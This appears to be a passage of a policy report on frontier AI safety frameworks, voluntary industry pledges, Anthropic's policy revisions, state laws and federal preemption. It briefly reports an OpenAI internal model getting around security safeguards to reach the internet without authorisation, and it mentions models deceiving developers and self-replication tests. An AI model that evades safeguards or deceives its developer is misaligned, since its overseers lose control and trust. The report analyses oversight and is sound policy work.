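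California wants an injunction as well as penalties, so a judge could order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. The nonprofits want far more. On 12 November, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A court is unlikely to halt an industry under a general law on unfair competition. A narrower order requiring better containment during tests is more plausible, and a developer's own published framework would be an obvious source for its terms.

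A post on the ALI Adviser, a legal blog, argues for a "malfunction doctrine" that would make these cases easier to win. A person injured by certain kinds of AI misbehaviour could take a negligence claim to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong. This would help plaintiffs who have no access to the training process. It would also make standards less important, because plaintiffs would no longer need one to show that the developer had been careless.

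According to the same argument, the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating poorly understood risks and disclosing what they find. The Texas defence tries to address this problem, but no change in doctrine would fully solve it. The November lawsuits give developers some reason for that caution, because both rely heavily on the companies' own warnings and assurances. Developers who don't investigate also risk liability, since a jury may decide that a reasonable developer would have done so.

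## Company safety frameworks after the pledges behind them

The frontier safety frameworks that lawyers now quote against AI developers grew partly out of pledges the companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024. The American, British and South Korean leaders who obtained those pledges have all left office. The large developers still test their models and publish results, but Anthropic, whose framework came first, has withdrawn its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

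### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to:

1. test models before release, with both internal and outside red teams
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
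3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, such as watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do, and on suitable uses
7. prioritise research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

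None of the eight commits a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing.

The companies made these commitments three months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and the commitments didn't depend on it, so Trump's revocation of the order didn't cancel them. By their own terms, they last until regulations covering substantially the same issues take effect. It's hard to tell whether that has happened, because California's SB 53 requires some of the promised reporting, but no US law covers all eight commitments, and nobody is responsible for declaring them expired.

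The next set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, went further. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

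Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out four days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the time of the Paris deadline. This timing suggests that the Seoul pledge helped spread the practice, at least among companies that hadn't already started.

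Trump eventually asked for a pledge of his own, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The one-page text calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including independent oversight by their boards and evaluation by outsiders. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Like the 2023 commitments, the accord refers to possible future laws, though only vaguely.

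### What keeps a practice going

The company pledges had no sponsor in the White House for the 20 months between the revocation and the accord. Several plausible reasons could explain why testing and reporting continued anyway, some with much better evidence than others.

Comparison with rivals has the most support. Anthropic (2026), in its review of the Responsible Scaling Policy, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight. It also reports that some companies built filters like its own against biological weapons requests. Anthropic has an interest in this account, which presents it as the leader that others followed.

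Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a more specific mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He claims that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Outsiders can't check this, but a later example is easier to verify. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access to the company much like an employee's.

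Staff probably help keep safety practices alive too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models and making sure the policy has enough resources. At least 200 employees receive each unredacted risk report, so quite a few people would notice if one failed to appear. Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. The effect of staff is still an inference, because there is no public case of them saving a practice that a chief executive wanted to end.

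Much the same applies to release routines and document templates. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has the same section headings as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), four revisions earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims and has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. The team writing the next report can update each claim instead of starting a new argument. This should make the report easier to write and a missing section easier to spot, but nobody has measured either effect.

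The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced five days after the 2023 White House commitments. One of those commitments was to set up or join such a forum. The Forum gives safety staff from competing companies a place to compare methods, whoever is president. Again, we can only infer whether it has kept any company from dropping a practice. Antitrust law also limits what competitors can agree on, and Constantin notes that Amodei wants a US waiver so that companies can coordinate.

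A company that expects legislators to require a safety framework soon also has little reason to dismantle the one it has. Anthropic hoped from the start that policies like its own would inform legislation, and it credits them with helping to shape SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice. Amodei's essay proposes five principles for a federal law and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of them.

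This last explanation is hard to separate from habit. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and companies could anticipate both. American developers therefore had only a few months with neither a sympathetic White House nor a binding law, and even then they had reason to prepare for a law. Continued reporting since 2026 is weak evidence of habit, because the largest developers would break the law if they stopped.

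### Anthropic's promise to stop

Commitments to stop have had no comparable legal support, and the history of Anthropic's policy shows what happened to one of them. Anthropic built the first version around if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood the models better.

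Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied a promise to stop, since a company that hadn't finished the safeguards would have to wait.

A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy qualified the promise by allowing the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same capability threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

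Anthropic also loosened other parts of the policy well before 2026:

- In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced tests specified in advance with a more general duty to show that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. The ability of a model to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically.
- Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one.
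- Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing model weights, from the threats that the third level's security had to withstand. Anthropic activated the third level for the first time that same month, May 2025.

Some of these changes had good reasons. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, arguing plausibly that the shorter deadline led to rushed tests. Even so, the company missed a voluntary deadline and then extended it, although the new version of its framework also added more internal checks and a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

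The old structure produced some safeguards. Anthropic says that to meet the third level, it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests, and that doing so was affordable. It was harder to say what would happen at a level the company couldn't afford or couldn't reach alone.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic completely rewrote its safety framework on 24 February 2026, giving three reasons for thinking the old design would fail at higher levels. First, its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, the US government had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of RAND's security levels, meant to stop top-priority operations by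 the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in two competitive situations |
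| Future safeguards | Required once a model passes a capability threshold | Company plans, plus recommendations for the industry |
| Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |
| Outside checks | Expert input on the company's assessments, and a yearly review of whether it followed its procedures | The yearly review, plus public external review of risk reports in some cases |
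| Public goals | No roadmap | A Frontier Safety Roadmap, on which the company grades itself |

Anthropic's policy requires it to state in a risk report how much danger it thinks remains from its models and why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If the company describes a safeguard in a report, it must either keep to that description or record noteworthy departures, usually in a later report. Anthropic can therefore weaken a safeguard if it tells the public, just as SB 53 lets companies weaken their legally required frameworks if they disclose the change. Anthropic should also try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

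The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", but some have been demanding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal of finding weaknesses in the company's own filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic was only moderately confident it could do this by 1 January 2027. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Another early goal was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, which the company had done by April.

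External review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. Anthropic's leaders decide whether each condition is met, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also judge that a report is too heavily redacted and can ask for a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

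An early trial suggests that the reviews can be more than a formality. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the August report's section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR was free to say so if it did.

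### The remaining commitments to delay

Version 3.4 still contains some commitments to delay. They are in an appendix about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
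- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A company in a close race will rarely have clear evidence that no rival is close behind. It will also struggle to show that every rival is safe, because rivals keep most of the relevant information secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either is true.

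Four revisions followed version 3.0 within five months, and none restored the old promise. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the trust its powers over external review, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, clarified that the research threshold requires progress to actually accelerate. Anthropic won't treat it as crossed if the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

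### The first serious test

Anthropic has since decided that it has met this threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company based the decision on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. Zinner's newsletter credits a bot as co-writer, which warrants some caution, but the quoted passages come from a public filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

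The threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. In August Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the same report that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers couldn't have known from it how close the figure was to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

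Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must also carry out its security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports on the results with external review. The policy doesn't require it to stop training during this work.

Version 2.2 also had a threshold for AI that dramatically sped up AI research, and crossing it required safeguards beyond the third level. A similar finding in 2025 would probably have obliged Anthropic to wait until those safeguards were ready. The comparison is imperfect because the company has redefined the threshold several times, and the current version counts expected as well as observed progress.

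On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

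Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic's 14-day period isn't in version 3.4, so for now it depends on an announcement.

These delays suggest that companies sometimes slow down without a binding promise, but they are a weaker safeguard than the one Anthropic gave up. Under an if-then commitment, outsiders know in advance what should trigger a stop and what has to happen before work resumes. When a company announces its own delay, it chooses both, and nobody can point to a broken rule if it decides in January that conditions are good enough.

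### How rivals treated competition

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on what other companies did. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

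Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left open whether the company would adopt the protocols, a decision that "may depend on whether" other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month limited its most serious category to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a capability that a competitor had already released might not count.

InfoQ reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a new safety framework covering the whole life of a frontier model. The new framework may treat competition differently, but the 2025 texts show that pressure to match rivals can weaken commitments as well as strengthen them. If several competitors have reserved the right to relax their commitments, a company that hasn't done so is the only one certain to be at a competitive disadvantage if it keeps its own.

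### Was the revision honest or a failure?

Anthropic argues that it couldn't responsibly deliver what the old policy promised. If one careful developer paused while others continued, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic could have kept the old wording and made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels weakly, but it says this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. It is right on that narrow point, because a modest promise that a company keeps is more useful to outsiders than an ambitious one with no content.

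Critics see the same events as evidence that a unilateral commitment lasts only while it is easy to keep. Promising in advance to stop was meant to bind the company when competition made stopping unattractive. In version 3.4 Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before it was tested, because it expected that keeping it would mean falling behind.

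Any company can justify continuing by pointing to reckless rivals. If each developer will stop only when the others do, none has to go first. Anthropic's commitments about competitors are meant to solve this by letting several careful companies slow down together. They depend on each company being able to check what the others are doing, so evaluators with inside access, or a law that applies to everyone, would make more difference than another change of wording.

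Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial sacrifice but considers its safety culture still inadequate. He writes that a developer can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". InfoQ, by contrast, quotes commenters who suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI are calling for limits to protect themselves from competitors.

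The critics seem right about the promise, although November's delay makes it harder to argue that Anthropic would never stop. But a delay of about six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that the original policy could have required.

In the Seoul pledge, Anthropic and fifteen other companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The revised policy, which lets Anthropic proceed because competitors would otherwise overtake it, is difficult to reconcile with that pledge. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company define intolerable risk, and so lets it take into account the risks that rivals create anyway. No government has pressed Anthropic on this conflict.

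Habit is one simple explanation for what has lasted. Anthropic tests models and writes reports several times a year, has experienced staff for this work, and produces results that are useful to customers and regulators. Before 2026 it had never had to carry out the open-ended pause in its policy, so it had no team or routine for one, and a pause would have cost it revenue from the first day.

The two sides disagree less about what should come next. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

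## How surviving references are repealed, preempted or rewritten

A company can rewrite its own safety framework at any time. A statute that cites an outside framework is harder to change, but the citation can still lose its force. The legislature can repeal the statute, federal law can displace it (preemption), or the publisher can rewrite the cited document. Colorado has repealed such a statute. The Trump administration has pursued preemption for a year and has told NIST to rewrite the AI RMF.

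### Repeal in Colorado

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024 despite public reservations. The Act covered "high-risk" AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Businesses using such a system had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. The Act also gave companies an affirmative defence if they found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with one of those frameworks. Texas omitted the duty to cure from its own version of the defence.

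The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. On 9 April xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The company argued, among other things, that the Act was too vague and burdened interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

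On 24 April the federal government moved to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. The department argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

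Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It drops the regulation of high-risk systems in favour of documentation, notices and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Developers must tell their business customers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Those customers must tell people when the technology will help decide something important about them. They must also explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

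Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as enacted, does not mention NIST, ISO or any other AI risk framework. It removes both the defence and the duty to run a risk programme. Complying with the new law is not a defence under other laws.

Colorado's SB 26-189 still refers to outside rules, but those rules are hard law. A lender that sends the notices required by federal credit law doesn't have to send a second set under the state law if the federal notice covers the same points. The attorney general must write rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and could in principle cite a NIST document in them. The citation would have little effect, because the new law doesn't require anyone to manage risk.

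The repeal also takes effect on 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the 2024 Act's duties have been in effect since 30 June 2026, with both references intact. Weiser confirmed that he wouldn't enforce the old law over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and nobody else had the power to. If Colorado ever required private businesses to take account of the AI RMF, the requirement lasted only six months, and businesses faced no real risk of enforcement during that time.

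The challengers objected to Colorado's rules on discrimination, and would have raised much the same objections if the Act had never mentioned NIST. The references disappeared because they were attached to duties that had become hard to defend politically and legally. Federal pressure probably hastened the repeal, but legislators had postponed the Act well before the Justice Department got involved. The AI RMF lost only a citation, and a company that built its risk programme for Colorado can still use it in Texas or show it to a customer who asks.

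### What Order 14365 can do to state law

A president can't repeal a state law, and an executive order can't preempt one by itself. Preemption generally needs an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make. President Trump's order of December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore works indirectly:

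- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Judges still decide whether the laws stand.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- Agencies must consider whether they can refuse discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws, unless a state agrees not to enforce those laws while it receives the money.
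- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- Two presidential advisers must draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state AI laws.

The grant condition is unusual because it could suspend a reference without changing its text. If Texas signed such an agreement over H.B. 149, its attorney general would stop bringing cases under the act, and companies would not need the NIST defence. Enforcement would resume when the grant ended, and companies would need the defence again.

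The advisers' draft cannot propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centres, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Texas's S.B. 1964, which ties a code for public agencies to the AI RMF, falls under the last exception, but most of H.B. 149 does not. The exceptions apply only to the proposal for Congress, so the task force could still sue over an exempt law.

Colorado is the order's clearest success, though it was the state legislature that passed the repeal. The order has achieved little elsewhere. Jenner & Block noted in its account of the April intervention that Commerce still hadn't published its list, which was due by 11 March. That delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission's step, because its deadline runs from the list's publication. xAI has also sued over a California law on disclosing training data, and it appealed after a district court refused to block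 the law.

States have kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following July. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies.

The frontier laws may also be harder to challenge than Colorado's was. They don't regulate discrimination, so the Justice Department's equal protection argument doesn't obviously apply to them. A First Amendment challenge is another possibility, since the order asks Commerce to identify laws that may violate the amendment by forcing companies to disclose information, and SB 53 consists largely of compulsory disclosure. Both arguments would be weak against the Texas defence because no company has to use it.

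### From preemption to a federal floor

Congress could preempt state laws directly, which the order can't do. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its most disputed feature is the three-year preemption described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording could preempt several state laws on developers, including all three frontier laws. California might then have been unable, for three years, to penalise developers for breaking their own safety frameworks.

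In return, the draft would have given CAISI, the federal testing office, a basis in statute, so that a later Commerce Secretary couldn't simply close it. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Hugging Face break-in might therefore have counted. But the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which the state laws cover.

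Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would preempt state law. That seems right as long as the federal duties were uncertain and the state duties were already law.

On 23 July, the same two sponsors and two more members from each party introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the bill would preempt new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally have kept control over how people deploy and use AI. Under that division, the Texas defence would probably have survived, but other states could no longer have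 copied SB 53.

Preemption then lost ground over the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws in exchange for imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Two days after that report, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking for a federal floor that states could exceed. It also wanted binding standards, complaining that the companies' recent transparency commitments were "ultimately only voluntary".

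In November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to make it such a floor. Two other proposals followed within weeks: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of the three preempts stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would leave to voluntary standards:

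| | Federal safety standards | Who evaluates the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding ones | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Set by the government and mandatory | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The FRONTIER Act would probably rely most on existing soft law, because without binding federal standards a verifier would likely check a model against the developer's own framework or accepted industry practice. The SAFE AI Act would do more to replace voluntary documents, by letting CAISI require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep to them. CAISI's staff could still draw on plenty of material from their voluntary testing.

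None of this is close to becoming law. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the House had voted on none of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take another 18 months to come into effect.

Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their own in the last weeks of the session. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, mention one possibility, a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but in October they thought it was far from a deal. With Democrats taking control of Congress in January, broad preemption looks less likely than it did in June.

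### Rewriting the AI RMF

When a state law refers to the AI RMF, NIST can change what the law means by revising the framework, without any action by the state. Of the deletions that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered, the one on diversity, equity and inclusion would affect the framework's structure, because one of its categories is a recommendation that organisations prioritise those aims in the workforce that manages AI risk. NIST would have to delete that category or give it a new subject.

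More than 16 months later, NIST is revising version 1.0 but hasn't replaced it. It has added to its guidance in the meantime. In December 2025, for example, it published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

Legal procedure doesn't explain the delay, because the AI RMF is only guidance. NIST could delete some phrases quickly, but a fuller revision would take longer, especially if NIST consulted as widely as it did on the original.

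### What a new edition would do to a Texas defendant

The defence in H.B. 149 refers to the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile, so a revision could change the terms of the defence while a company's case is under way.

Suppose a company sells a voice assistant in Texas, and in January 2028 one of its teams starts storing customers' voiceprints without consent. In March, NIST publishes a new edition of the profile that drops the actions on misinformation and adds tests for AI agents. The company's internal reviewers discover the voiceprints in May. The company fails to fix the problem within the 60 days the act allows, and the attorney general sues in September.

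The company has followed the 2024 edition carefully. NIST's deletions don't hurt it, because it has only done some work on misinformation that the defence no longer requires. The additions are a problem because the company never ran the new tests, so the attorney general can argue that it didn't "substantially" comply with the edition in force when it found the violation.

The company could reasonably point out that the 2024 edition was current when the violation began, and that two months is very little time to rebuild a testing programme. It could also argue that the 2024 edition still counts as "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework, even though NIST has replaced it. If a court agreed, companies could choose between old and new editions, and the dynamic reference would lose much of its effect.

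If the legislature had named the 2024 edition instead, the company's records would be as good in September as they were in January, regardless of what NIST did in between. But a newer competitor that started work in April and followed only the March edition would have done nothing about misinformation, and might fail the test for ignoring advice that NIST had withdrawn. The competitor would then be relying on the clause about other frameworks, instead of the company.

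Storing the voiceprints without consent remains illegal under the act in both cases. NIST's revision changes only how hard it is to establish one defence, which becomes easier if NIST mostly deletes material.

S.B. 1964 contains a real static reference to AI RMF 1.0, which includes the category on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Texas has been closing DEI programmes in its own agencies and universities, so it would be odd for its statute to preserve the category after the federal government had removed it. In practice, the wording "aligns with" is probably loose enough for the department to leave the category out.

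### How hard each route is

| | Who must act | Record so far | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | State legislature and governor | Two years in Colorado between the two signatures | The framework, and other laws and contracts that cite it |
| Court challenge | A plaintiff and a federal judge | 18 days in Colorado from complaint to temporary order | The state's text, at least until a final ruling or repeal |
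| Preemption by statute | Congress and the president | No law a year after Order 14365 | State text without effect, possibly only for a few years |
| Rewriting | NIST | No new edition of the AI RMF since the Action Plan | The citation, with new content if the reference is dynamic |

The court challenge worked fastest by far, but the law it targeted had an arguable constitutional flaw, and the state government already wanted to change that law. California's legislature shows no sign of wanting to repeal SB 53, so a challenger there would need to win in court.

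A preemption statute would do the most damage at once, because it could disable references in several states. Its reach would depend heavily on its wording. A law aimed at frontier developers would override SB 53 but not the Texas code for public agencies. Preemption for three years would presumably let the state laws resume afterwards, though companies might by then have dropped the staff and routines they used to comply. Private contracts that copied a framework's text would mostly continue, since a ban on state regulation doesn't normally cancel agreements between companies.

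Rewriting a framework takes fewer people and attracts less attention than repealing or preempting the laws that cite it. Colorado's repeal took hearings, a lawsuit and two rounds of legislation, all in public, whereas a company might not notice an edit to the Generative AI Profile until its lawyers next checked NIST's website. Laws that refer only to "industry-consensus best practices" are much less exposed to such edits, but that wording does not protect them from preemption by Congress.

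## Evidence on whether frameworks change what frontier developers do

A citation in a Texas statute does little for safety if OpenAI and Anthropic would train and test their models the same way without it. Finding out requires measuring separately whether a company published something, whether it did what it wrote, and whether it would have done so anyway.

The evidence is strongest on what companies have promised, weaker on whether they kept those promises, and weakest on whether the promises changed what they did. Anyone can check what a company has published, but checking whether it did what it promised usually requires access to the company. Nobody can directly observe what it would have done without the promise.

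### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. They used evidence up to 31 December 2024.

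OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), though it had signed only in July 2024 and so had five months to show results. The average was about 16 indicators (53%).

Because every indicator counts equally, the scoring favours companies that write a lot. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights. A company that disclosed nothing about how it protects its weights could still score 90%.

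The most striking result was for weight security, where companies averaged 17%. Three indicators for each of 16 companies made 48 points available, so the companies earned about eight in total. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of them, and the other 11 companies got none.

A company may have scored zero because it disclosed nothing, not because it broke its promise. The three indicators cover cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company could have all three and prefer not to describe them publicly, since the details could help potential thieves. Companies promised publication in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, so they could honour the other seven in full without publishing anything about them. Some of the companies also had few weights to protect because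 they mostly didn't develop models.

DeepSeek illustrates the problem, although it wasn't among the 16. It was one of 17 Chinese companies that pledged in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the evaluations. Those tests would have received no credit from Wang and colleagues, who counted only companies' own disclosures and not press reports.

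Earning points also doesn't necessarily show that the commitments changed a company's behavior. The automated part of the search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies didn't sign until July, so a company might have earned points for things it did before signing. Some indicators are also very broad, such as whether the company advances AI safety research, which Anthropic would surely have done without the White House commitments.

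The top six places in the study went to the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and early signatories tended to rank above later ones. Peer pressure might explain this, but so might resources, since the Forum's members were large developers with plenty of staff to test models and write about the tests. The study also has no comparison group of companies that never signed.

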